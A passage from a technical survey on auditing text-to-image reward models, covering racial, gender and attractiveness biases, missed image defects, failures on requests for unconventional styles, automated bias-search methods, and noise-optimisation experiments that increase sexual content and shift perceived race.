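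HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for words such as "dishonest". This looks like a general preference for White faces that has little to do with the prompt. The preference could come from the underlying CLIP and BLIP models, or from generators that drew White faces better in the training pictures. It is probably not just raters favouring people like themselves, since the raters for both models worked with Chinese translations, yet both models ranked Asian faces lowest.

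Unlike these two, VQAScore measures only how well an image matches its text, so a high score for "a photo of a dishonest person" means that the model associates the face with dishonesty. Averaging scores over positive and negative prompts could hide the racial gap.

Occupations produced the largest gender gaps, especially on CausalFace. Averaged over the five reward models, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps named an occupation, as did 23.4 of the 30 with the largest interactions between race and gender. These counts mean little unless we know what share of all prompts named occupations. If most did, occupation prompts would fill most of the top 30 even if they were no more biased than the others.

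The effect of occupation was weaker on SocialCounterfactuals than on CausalFace. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that a uniform or a workplace gives the reward model something else to match with the prompt. CausalFace has only faces, so perceived gender may be one of the few clues available when the prompt is "nurse". On SocialCounterfactuals, the prompts with large gender gaps also included "dominated", "meek", "thug" and "seductive".

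The gender gaps tended to follow each occupation's gender balance in US employment figures, but the reward models also scored men higher for a substantial number of occupations in which most workers are women, and the reverse did not happen. This suggests two biases, one towards occupational stereotypes and one towards men in general. An auditor can separate them by plotting the gender gap against the share of women in each job and fitting a line. The slope measures the stereotype bias, and the line's height at 47.1%, the share of women in the whole workforce, measures the general bias.

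The gender result may not hold across versions of a reward model, since Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 strongly favoured men while HPSv2.1 slightly favoured women.

### Editing one facial feature at a time

Attributes other than race and gender can also affect a score. Mannering and colleagues tested the 40 facial attributes labeled in the CelebA-HQ portrait collection, such as blond hair and a double chin. They edited 100 portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a model that encodes a picture so that a program can strengthen or weaken a single attribute. Making four edits of random strength per attribute to each portrait produced 16,000 images. They scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated the correlation, r, between edit strength and score.

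| Reward model | Strongest correlate | Second strongest | "Attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | Chubby (−0.58) | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | Young (0.56) | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | Oval face (0.47) | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | Pointy nose (0.49) | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | Wearing necklace (−0.34) | 0.30 |

Attractiveness correlated most strongly with score for four of the five human preference models, although for MPS it tied with a pointy nose to two decimal places. With 400 images per attribute, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.56, so the order of the top attributes is uncertain for MPS and HPSv3 but clearer for HPSv2.1. ImageReward's low scores for narrow eyes may be related to its low ranking of Asian faces, but people of any race may narrow their eyes in a photograph, for example when smiling.

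Mannering and colleagues used CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor as controls, describing them as models that had not learned from human preferences. Attractiveness was not among the top five correlates of either model's scores. CLIP is a good control because several of the preference models started from it and seem to have acquired the bias in later training. The LAION predictor is a poor control because its developer fitted it to ratings of how much people liked each image.

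The measured bias also depends on the caption. Mannering and colleagues repeated the attractiveness test with an empty caption, a caption based on the edited attribute, and a description of each image written by a language model. The detailed descriptions tended to weaken the correlation and removed it for ImageReward, but the bias persisted in the other four models with every type of caption. Tests with vague captions may therefore overstate a system's bias in use, particularly if a prompt enhancer expands every request into a paragraph.

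Edited pictures can contain artefacts, so the team also tested real photographs. They focused on HPSv3, the only one of the five models whose training data included real images. HPSv3 scores had a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings of facial beauty, on a scale from 1 to 5, in the SCUT-FBP5500 dataset. The correlation was also 0.35 on CelebA-HQ, where faces are labelled either attractive or not. If about half the CelebA-HQ faces are labelled attractive, the mean scores of the two groups differ by about 0.75 standard deviations, which is enough to matter in best-of-N selection.

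The researchers also used LASSO, a form of linear regression with a penalty that removes weak predictors as it increases, to predict HPSv3 scores from the CelebA-HQ attributes. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. This gap suggests that the other labels add fairly little once attractiveness is in the model. The fact that "attractive" dropped out last adds little new evidence, because when all the attributes are on the same scale, the last one left is always the one most strongly correlated with the score.

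An edit keeps the person the same but may damage the picture or change other features. The photographs have no editing artefacts, but they show different people, and the more attractive people may have had better lighting and make-up. Both tests found a bias in the same direction, so a real bias is quite likely, but neither test reliably estimates its size.

### The bias test in MJ-Bench

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, tests more attributes but can't show which groups a reward model favours. It uses edited pictures of people linked to 80 occupations and 60 university subjects. The occupation pictures vary in age, race, gender (including non-binary), nationality and religion, which gives 1,080 combinations per occupation.

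The researchers hold that an unbiased judge gives every version of an image the same score. Their main measure is the share of pairs whose scores differ by less than a set threshold. They also tested whether each judge picks the image that fits its prompt better, and counted a near-tie as an error.

| Reward model | Bias test: pairs with nearly equal scores | Prompt-match test: correct choices |
|---|---|---|
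| BLIP-v2 | 68.7% | 17.3% |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 61.4% | 32.4% |
| CLIP | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | 55.0% | 47.3% |
| ImageReward | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| PickScore | 31.0% | 58.8% |

The models rank in exactly opposite order in the two columns. BLIP-v2 looks the least biased, but it is also very bad at telling a good match from a poor one. A model that gives all images nearly the same score passes the bias test and fails the matching test. PickScore separates images by larger margins, so the bias test penalises it for differences of every kind. The bias figures therefore can't be read as a ranking of fairness.

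The benchmark's other two measures divide the spread of the scores by their average. The paper's appendix first rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, which can bring the average close to zero and make the result meaningless. With the twelve invented doctor scores above, the rescaled average is exactly zero, so neither measure is defined.

The answer scale strongly affected the results for vision-language models. GPT-4o passed the bias test on 26.2% to 74.3% of pairs, depending on whether the scale used numbers or words and how many steps it had. Chen and colleagues asked these models how likely it was that the person shown did the job. This question invites a guess based on demographics and differs from asking whether the picture is good.

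Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) expanded the benchmark from four areas to six in its conference version and kept bias as one of them. They report that vision-language models give more accurate feedback on bias than the smaller scoring models. Some of the same researchers then turned to video in *MJ-Video* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which lists generation bias among the problems it addresses.

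### When the images or prompts cause the gap

The images within each set are only approximately matched in all these studies. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that theirs often differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details. Some differences are unavoidable. A picture can show someone's religion only through clothing, symbols or setting, so a test of religion partly measures how the reward model scores those features.

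Image quality is a more serious problem, since a gap in scores may reflect sharper pictures of one group. The auditor can ask people to compare the image quality within a sample of pairs, or add measured sharpness and brightness to the regression. The auditor can also run each picture through the editing program without changing the attribute. If that alone lowers the score, the program is leaving artefacts, and the auditor should compare edited pictures only with other edited pictures.

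Even perfect editing software can't separate some attributes. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that an edit for attractiveness may also change features that go with it. CelebA-HQ's annotators may have labeled young, slim faces attractive more often, and the editing program would have learned this association from their labels. PickScore's correlations with "attractive" (0.64) and "young" (0.56) could therefore largely reflect the same preference. An auditor can test this by changing age while people confirm that attractiveness stays the same, then changing attractiveness while they confirm that age stays the same. If the two always change together, the audit report should name them together.

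Edits of the same strength can also change an image by different amounts. Strengthening "attractive" by 0.5 may alter the whole face, while the same increase in "wearing necklace" alters a few pixels at the neck. Part of attractiveness's lead may therefore come from the larger visual change. Rating how different each edited face looks would allow a fairer comparison.

Unusual prompts can also make the scores unreliable. People rarely ask an image generator for "a photo of a meek person", so the preference models may have seen few examples like it, and their scores may be close to arbitrary. Abdel Magid and colleagues accept that some of their prompts may fall outside the range of the training data, but point out that the disparities are consistent across models and datasets. That consistency is reassuring, but CLIP, HPS and PickScore are related models and may respond to unusual prompts in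 similar ways. An auditor can check for this by taking real prompts from the product's logs, removing any that mention the attribute, and seeing whether the gap remains. Scores for real photographs may be unreliable for the same reason if the reward model learned only from generated images.

### Many tests and small gaps

Abdel Magid and colleagues used p < 0.05 to identify systematic differences, then compared the size of the coefficients. Their stereotype prompts contain 39 adjectives. If an auditor scored each one with five reward models on three image collections and tested only the gender coefficient, they would run 585 tests. About 29 would be significant by chance if none of the models had any gender bias.

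The Holm method corrects for this. With 585 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/585, the next below 0.05/584, and so on until one fails. A simpler safeguard is to find the largest gaps in one collection of images and test only those in another. This also deals with a second problem. The largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large, so a list of the 30 biggest gaps will tend to exaggerate them.

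With enough images, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. At about 3,100 independent images per group, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations is significant at the 5% level. Under the assumptions used earlier for best-of-N selection, a gap that small would raise a group's share of the selected images from 50% to only about 52% at N = 16, compared with 71% for a gap of half a standard deviation.

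A correlation doesn't give the size of the gap either. HPSv2.1's correlation of 0.68 means that edit strength accounts for 46% of the variation in scores among those edited faces. Ordinary generated images differ in other ways too. When Mannering and colleagues scored images from five generators with the prompts that produced them, predicted attractiveness correlated with the scores of PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 at between 0.07 and 0.35.

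Standardising the scores can hide this problem. Suppose the raw gap between two groups is 0.4 in two collections of images. In a collection of plain portraits, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised gap is 0.8. In a collection of varied workplace scenes, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.6, it is 0.25. Abdel Magid and colleagues standardised within each collection, so this arithmetic could explain some of the apparent weakening on SocialCounterfactuals. For an audit, the most useful standard deviation is that of the base model's own images for a single prompt, because selection and GRPO compare those images with one another.

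A raw gap is sometimes easier to understand as a predicted win rate. PickScore's scores can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, so a gap of 0.4 means a predicted 60% chance that people choose the higher-scoring picture. In an example from Mannering and colleagues, an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, scored 20.52 on PickScore. An unattractive face from the much newer GPT-Image-2, with no obvious defects, scored 20.03. PickScore therefore predicts that 62% of people would choose the defective picture. The researchers picked the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

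### What a score gap predicts about generated images

The tilting formula depends on the score gap among the generator's own images, which are not matched, so a gap on matched images doesn't prove that optimisation will change who appears. Suppose a reward model scores White-looking doctors 0.3 higher than Black-looking ones when everything else is equal. If the base model draws its Black-looking doctors more sharply, and the extra sharpness adds 0.4 to their score, they score 0.1 higher overall. Optimisation would then raise their share, even though the reward model is biased against them.

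How the reward is used also matters. Gradient-based methods depend on how the score changes as an image changes, which comparing two finished portraits doesn't measure. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that the high ranking of White faces could explain why their noise optimisation turned other faces White. This is plausible for HPS and ImageReward, which show both effects, but the two experiments used different images, so the evidence for a link is indirect.

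An auditor can estimate how best-of-N selection will change each group's share of the images without generating many more of them. The auditor generates about 1,000 images for one prompt with the base model, scores them all and labels the perceived attribute in each. A program then draws N of them at random, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats this thousands of times. Each group's share of the kept images is a direct estimate of its share after selection for that prompt, and it includes the effects of sharpness, lighting and unequal spread in the groups' scores. The auditor can then shift each group's scores to remove the gap found on matched images and run the program again, which gives a rough estimate of how much of the change is due to the bias itself.

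## Looking for defects and styles the score misjudges

Matched images can also reveal blind spots. Here the auditor changes something that should lower the score and checks whether it does.

### Pairing sound images with flawed ones

The auditor collects two images for the same prompt, one sound and one with a visible defect, such as a sixth finger. Several people who haven't seen the scores confirm which image is flawed and that both match the prompt about equally well. The reward model then scores both. The result is correct if the sound image scores higher, wrong if the flawed one does, and a tie if the scores are equal.

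Ties belong in their own column because, under the tilting formula, a tie leaves the defect as common after training as before, while a wrong answer makes it more common.

Hong and colleagues built 202 such pairs from generated images and had people label the defects. They calculated accuracy by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a wrong answer. The last two columns below show the accuracy recalculated under other rules.

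| Reward | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy, ties count half | Ties dropped | Ties count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

Grounding DINO is an object detector, and the reward based on it checks whether the objects in the prompt are present. A toaster with a warped edge still counts as a toaster, so most pairs tie. Its accuracy comes from

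(46 × 1 + 143 × 0.5 + 13 × 0) / 202 = 117.5 / 202 = 0.58

Ties account for 71.5 of the detector's 117.5 points. If you drop them, the detector is right in 46 of 59 pairs, or 78%, and looks better than ImageReward, even though ImageReward recognised the sound image almost three times as often. An auditor should therefore publish the number of correct, wrong and tied pairs.

HPS is about as accurate as the detector but fails differently. It never gave the two images in a pair the same score, and it scored the flawed image higher in 94 pairs, compared with 13 for the detector. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave the unflawed image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, a large gap given the narrow range of HPS scores.

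With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so HPS's result is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The aesthetic score did slightly worse than chance (p ≈ 0.02). ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues designed to detect such defects, reached 0.80.

### Why an older test gave much better results

Chen and colleagues had run a paired-defect test in MJ-Bench, with very different results. They started from generated images and real photographs of people. They made the flawed versions by blurring the picture or by masking a region, such as a hand or face, and having an inpainting program redraw it badly. They reported accuracy both with ties counted as wrong and with ties dropped. Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly the share of pairs that were not ties.

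| Reward | MJ-Bench, ties count as wrong | MJ-Bench, ties dropped | Implied share of ties | Hong and colleagues, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 67.3% | 93.5% | 28% | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 69.6% | 92.5% | 25% | 42% |
| ImageReward | 63.5% | 81.8% | 22% | 68% |

The number of ties in MJ-Bench depends partly on the threshold below which Chen and colleagues counted a difference as a tie. The two studies also used different versions of HPS. But neither fact explains why the aesthetic score was right 92.5% of the time in one test and 42% in the other.

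The results probably differ because of how the image pairs were made. In MJ-Bench, the two images are identical except for the damage, so no other difference can offset it in the score. Blur is also easy to detect because it affects the whole image. Hong and colleagues paired images that share a prompt but can differ in colour, lighting and composition. If the flawed image is more vivid, HPS may penalise the defect and still score that image higher.

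An auditor should run both kinds of test. Edited pairs show whether the reward model can detect a defect. Pairs of separately generated images show whether the defect lowers the score more than the attractive features that come with it raise it, which is closer to what happens during optimisation. It also helps to report each type of defect separately, since a model that detects blur well may still miss malformed hands.

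Labelled examples of image defects are becoming easier to find. *ArtifactLens* (2026) combines existing human-labelled collections into one test suite, and argues that a few hundred labels are enough to build a detector from a vision-language model. An auditor who uses such a detector also has to check it for false alarms. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) tests for these by pairing each flawed image with a clean one and asking the model about the same defect in both. For the clean image, the correct answer is that none of the described defects is present.

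### Images meant to be ugly, abstract or sad

Users sometimes ask for an apparent flaw, such as blur, clashing colours or a frightened face. A reward model that takes the prompt into account should then score the picture they asked for above a prettier one. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models often score the prettier picture higher.

They took 300 captions from COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, and selected two to four of 12 visual qualities for each, such as lighting, colour, detail and emotion. A language model then rewrote the caption to request versions of those qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or a gloomy mood. Image generators produced one picture from each version of the caption, and the reward models scored both pictures against the rewritten caption. A vision-language model judged which picture fitted the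 request better, and its judgments agreed well with those of human raters (kappa 0.80).

| Model | Chose the better-fitting image | AUROC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

The percentages are less impressive than they look. The F1 scores published with most of them imply that the deliberately unattractive image was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, so a program that always chose it would score about 90%. (BLIP's F1 score doesn't fit that share, so its row may contain an error.) AUROC corrects for the imbalance, but it depends heavily on the pairs in which the other image was right. There are a few dozen of these at most, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

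HPSv3 clearly fails on either measure. For one prompt that asked for a low-quality, noisy picture, it gave 11.56 to the conventional image and 0.17 to the requested one. CLIP and BLIP did much better, which suggests that models of this kind can follow such prompts and that preference training weakens this ability. The comparison is weaker evidence about HPSv3 because the test didn't include its base model, Qwen2-VL.

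In a narrower test, the team changed only the emotion. They generated pictures of happy people, used an editing model to make the people angry, fearful or sad, and scored both pictures in each pair against a prompt that described the negative emotion.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

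HPSv3 usually scored the happy face higher even when the prompt asked for an angry one. But the other picture was always an edited version of the happy one, so editing artefacts may have lowered some scores. Editing sad faces to look happy would show how much these artefacts matter.

### Photographs and historical paintings

Guo and colleagues also tested pictures made by people, selecting 2,928 AVA contest photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure or similar effects. They used Z-Image Turbo to generate a clean counterpart of each from a caption that left out the effect. Although the scoring prompt requested the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that imitated damaged or ageing film.

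The photograph and its counterpart differ in more than style, because the counterpart is a generated image. Z-Image's developers also tuned it with a reward model, so its pictures may have features that generally score well. The average score gap therefore can't be attributed to blur or grain alone.

To compare with historical art, the team captioned about 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset and scored them with HPSv3. The average was 5.86, which would have ranked the paintings tenth of 12 on the HPSv3 leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while AI images with high aesthetic scores typically get 10 to 15. The captions did describe the paintings. BLIP gave the pairs an average match score of 0.996, which fell to 0.086 when the team shuffled the captions.

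Comparing the paintings with the generators on the leaderboard isn't fair, because the generators were given different prompts and HPSv3 scores depend on the prompt. The captions were also written to describe finished paintings, whereas generators have to make images that fit a given prompt. As with the museum art scored by the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, the low average shows that the score is a poor measure of artistic value, but it doesn't show which features of the paintings lowered their scores.

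### The case for a default taste

One objection to Guo and colleagues is that most users want attractive pictures, so it makes sense for a product to use a reward model that favours such pictures, and that many of the requested effects are technical flaws anyway. Guo and colleagues answer that only low clarity could count as a flaw, and that photographers often blur pictures on purpose. They add that pleasing the majority doesn't justify overriding everyone else.

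The two sides partly agree. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste when the user hasn't specified anything, and they say the reward models are doing what their developers trained them to do. The HPDv2 instructions, for example, let a more appealing image outrank one that fits the prompt better. Guo and colleagues object to general taste overriding an explicit request, and nearly all their tests involve explicit requests. A default taste can't justify scoring a happy face above an angry one when the prompt asks for an angry face.

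The same problem shows up in some tuned generators. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. When prompted for an unconventional style, it produced a picture that fitted the request better than its ordinary picture only about 36% of the time. It also drew happy faces more convincingly than the original FLUX, but angry, fearful and sad ones less convincingly. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore showed no detectable drop in how often it followed requests for unconventional styles (p = 0.57), so tuning on a preference reward doesn't always have this effect.

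A system can meet both goals. Google's Nano Banana changed its pictures far more than the other generators did when the prompt asked for an unattractive style, and Guo and colleagues report that it also makes high-quality conventional images. This evidence doesn't show how many users want unconventional pictures, but a developer could count such requests in the product's logs. Ignoring even a rare request is still a blind spot if the developer's definition of quality includes following the prompt.

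### Searching for failures nobody has listed

Every test so far starts from a list of defects or styles. Mannering and colleagues came closest to an open search by editing 40 facial attributes, but their test couldn't find anything outside CelebA-HQ's labels. Abdel Magid and colleagues observed in 2026 that benchmarks now test generators for fairness, safety and toxicity, but that preference-based rewards have not been tested as rigorously.

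The simplest open-ended method is to look through failures and group them. Ban and colleagues did this with 205 failures from a generator they had tuned on several rewards, and found two recurring patterns. One was garbled text that the prompt hadn't requested, such as meaningless writing on a napkin. The other was a drift towards cinematic photorealism when the prompt explicitly asked for another style, which is the problem Guo and colleagues describe. Developers can use this method without predicting what might go wrong, but it only finds failures that one training run happened to produce, after they have already spent the compute on training.

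Interactive tools help people look more widely. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents one for auditing image generators. The tool summarizes a large set of images as a scene graph, a diagram that links objects to their attributes, with charts of how often each attribute occurs. A language model suggests further prompts and criteria. In a study with 24 participants, people tried more prompts and criteria when they had both the visual summary and the suggestions than when they had neither, but the study doesn't show that they found more real problems. To use such a tool on a reward model, an auditor could compare the scene graphs for high-scoring and low-scoring images.

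Other methods automate the search for prompts that expose a generator's biases. *MineTheGap* (2025) does this by repeatedly mutating prompts. The biases it found most often concerned the setting of the picture, so an audit limited to the people in the images would miss them. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) also searches for such prompts without a human-written benchmark, and proposes the method for checking models that developers have already tried to debias.

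A search that tests thousands of ideas will find some patterns by chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) limits the expected share of false findings among those it reports. In image generators, it looked for preferences about the colour of cats and the hand people use. When the prompt mentioned neither hand, one model showed right-handed actions more often in sports than in everyday tasks such as writing.

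### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-describes another network's internal representation as a small number of active features from a very large set. Many of these features match something a person can name. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 32,000 features on DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels. They took real images with captions, generated new images from the captions, and compared how strongly each feature was active in the two sets:

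δ = 1 / (1 + e^−(average in generated images − average in real images))

A value of 0.5 means no difference. They flagged features below 0.1 as suppressed and above 0.9 as exaggerated, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 in either direction. Across four generators, the suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while wood-grain backgrounds and palm trees were exaggerated. An auditor probably wouldn't have thought to list any of these in advance.

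Bohacek and colleagues did not apply the method to a reward model. An auditor could do so by using high-scoring and low-scoring images for the same prompts as the two sets. With 32,000 features to compare, the auditor would have to correct for chance findings and then test the remaining features by editing images.

Work on text also gives some reason for caution. The LessWrong post *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* reports low expectations for finding unwanted features across a large dataset this way, because its own attempt missed some of the features that affected the reward. It suggests that more computing power and better autoencoders could help.

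Another option is to design the score to be interpretable from the start. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) does this for text, so each score can be traced to a few features. *From Concepts to Judgments* (2026) does something similar for images, with an aesthetic score that is a weighted sum of named concepts. An auditor can inspect those weights directly, but they don't explain the scores of existing models such as PickScore.

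### Methods developed for text reward models

The most complete search procedures come from research on language models. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, gave a language model a set of answers with their reward scores and asked it which attributes the high-scoring answers shared. Other models then rewrote answers to add or remove each attribute with as few other changes as possible. The strength of a bias is

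average of (score with the attribute − score without it)

An attribute counts as a bias if this number is positive and a separate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) prefers the version without it more than half the time. The program keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations on them and repeats the test. A final check uses new prompts and three different rewriting models.

On a leading text reward model, the search produced 17 candidates, of which 10 held up on unseen data. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words. The program found it by starting from a single answer that contained a typo. It tested spelling errors, which lowered the score, then repeated words, which lowered it further, then extra spacing, which raised it. The method needs only the reward model's scores, so it could work on a private model if the developer allowed enough queries.

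In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. They tested whether adding the feature named in the explanation to the losing answer raised its score, and whether removing it from the winning answer lowered its score. After training on the test results, their best explainer for one reward model passed both tests 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, so many plausible explanations still failed. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six likely ways to game a reward model, including padding and overconfident wording.

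A search also needs a human baseline, because a reward model may favour a feature that people like too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used two measures for this:

skew = share of pairs in which the reward model scores the altered version higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree

People compared 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, with three judgments per pair. The reward models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred the lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for vague answers and for those full of jargon, and it averaged 39.4% across all five features.

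Both measures would also work for images. Suppose a reward model scores the more saturated picture higher in 80 of 100 pairs, and people prefer it in 60. The skews differ by 20 points, but the model's choices could differ from people's on 20 to 60 pairs, so an auditor has to compare the choices pair by pair.

| Method | What the studies tested | Tried on an existing image reward model? |
|---|---|---|
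| Paired defects | Image reward models | Yes |
| Requests for unconventional styles | Image reward models and generators | Yes |
| Editing a fixed list of facial attributes | Image reward models | Yes |
| Grouping failures by hand | A reward-tuned image generator | Only through its effects |
| Vipera and automated prompt search | Image generators | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | Image generators and text reward models | No |
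| Automated hypotheses and counterfactual explainers | Text reward models | No |
| Skew and miscalibration against a human baseline | Text reward models | No |

Adapting the search by Wang and colleagues to images would be fairly straightforward. A vision-language model would compare high-scoring and low-scoring images for one prompt and propose features that differ between them. An editing program would then add or remove each feature, and the auditor would keep the features that raise the score but that people dislike.

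Images create two extra difficulties. Editing a picture often changes more than the intended feature, so the auditor needs the control for editing artefacts described earlier. A search that works through verbal descriptions also can't find patterns that are hard to put into words, such as faint high-frequency noise. To find those, the auditor has to optimise images against the reward and see what appears.

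## Optimising a fixed generator against the reward

An auditor can use noise optimisation to see where a reward model pushes images, without training any model. The auditor adjusts the generator's input noise to raise an image's score, then checks what has changed in the image, including the people shown. This is a stress test, because following the gradient can lead to images that ordinary use would almost never produce. It can expose a bias that scoring finished images would miss, but it doesn't measure how often users would see the same change.

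### How ReNO adjusts the noise

The two main audits of this kind both use ReNO. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, designed the method to improve pictures. For a generator G, a prompt p and noise ε, the picture is G(ε, p), and the aim is to find the noise that maximises

K(ε) + sum of λ × R(G(ε, p), p)

where R is a reward model's score, λ is its weight, and the sum covers all the reward models in use. From a random start, each step moves the noise along the gradient of this expression, following the update rule given earlier for a single reward.

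K keeps the noise at a realistic length. If the noise consists of d numbers and ‖ε‖ is its length, then

K(ε) = (d − 1) × log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖² / 2

K peaks where ‖ε‖ = √(d − 1). For the generator SD-Turbo, d is 16,384, so the peak is at about 128. K depends only on the length of the noise vector ε, so changing the vector's direction incurs no penalty.

ReNO also limits the gradient at each step to a length of 0.1, which Eyring and colleagues say prevents changes that would completely alter the picture. This limit is fairly loose. With their step size of 5 and momentum of 0.9, noise that always moved in the same direction could travel 205 units in 50 steps and 455 in 100, while two independent noise samples for SD-Turbo are only about 181 units apart. Real gradients change direction, so the noise travels less far, but the method doesn't guarantee that the same person stays in the picture.

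Keeping the noise close to its starting point doesn't guarantee that the image stays close to the original. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proves this and shows tiny changes in noise that produce markedly different pictures. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that another method's noise penalty did not eliminate reward hacking on PickScore.

ReNO avoids generators with many steps because the gradient has to pass back through every step and can explode or vanish. With a one-step generator, optimising an image takes 20 to 50 seconds, compared with 10 to 40 minutes for earlier methods.

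### Counting who changes

The auditor first collects noises that produce pictures of each group under a prompt that names no group. They then optimise each noise against the reward, label the pictures from before and after optimisation with the same classifier, and count how often the group label changes. The counts below are invented.

| Before | White after | Black after | Asian after | Latino after | Total |
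|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Black | 21 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Asian | 12 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| Latino | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Here 42 of the 60 non-White images (70%) became White. Averaging the rates for the three non-White groups gives 73%, because the small Latino group then counts as much as the others. An audit report should give the row totals so readers can tell which figure it uses and how many images that figure is based on.

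### Sexual content

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO for two experiments on the one-step generators SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD. They optimised for one reward at a time: PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor or a control.

The first experiment measured sexual content. Each prompt described a full-body photo of a male or female person, and some also specified one of six races, one of 35 contexts, or both. The contexts ranged from eating a pizza to running on a beach. Every combination was used, for a total of 504 prompts. Because every prompt specified a gender, the comparison between men and women didn't depend on which gender the generator produced by default.

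Optimising against PickScore raised the rate of sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. It also increased skin exposure 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest rise in sexual content for any pair of reward and generator was 25 percentage points, with PickScore on PixArt-α. ImageReward and the aesthetic score produced similar gender gaps on SD-Turbo.

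The generators may have drawn women in more revealing clothes before optimisation, in which case the same amount of undressing would push more women than men past the classifier's threshold. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because skin exposure has no threshold and showed nearly as large a gap. The published examples also show people losing clothes and taking sexualised poses during optimisation.

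The experiment doesn't show why PickScore had the strongest effect. A plausible cause is that the users who supplied its training data preferred sexual images. An auditor could test this by removing sexual prompts and images from the data, retraining PickScore and repeating the experiment.

### Perceived race and gender

The second experiment used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". It covered 15 occupations and eight groups (four races by two genders), or 120 combinations. The generators rarely produce images of some of these groups when the prompt doesn't name them, so the team searched for suitable starting noise instead of sampling until they found it.

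For each combination, Abdel Magid and colleagues generated three reference pictures with another model, FLUX.1-dev, using a prompt that named the race and gender. They then adjusted random noise to lower a loss based on CLIP:

loss = distance from the reference pictures + α × (distance from wanted descriptions + closeness to unwanted ones)

The wanted descriptions included "Black female doctor", and the unwanted ones included the opposite gender and "two people". Searching with the neutral prompt alone often failed, so the team ran 200 steps with a prompt that named the gender, then 200 with the neutral one. Some searches still failed, which left groups of unequal size. They therefore labelled every starting picture by its appearance instead of assuming the search had worked.

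They then ran ReNO with the neutral prompt and labelled the result.

| Reward | Non-White images that became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Images that started White overwhelmingly stayed White. With HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the images of Black subjects became White.

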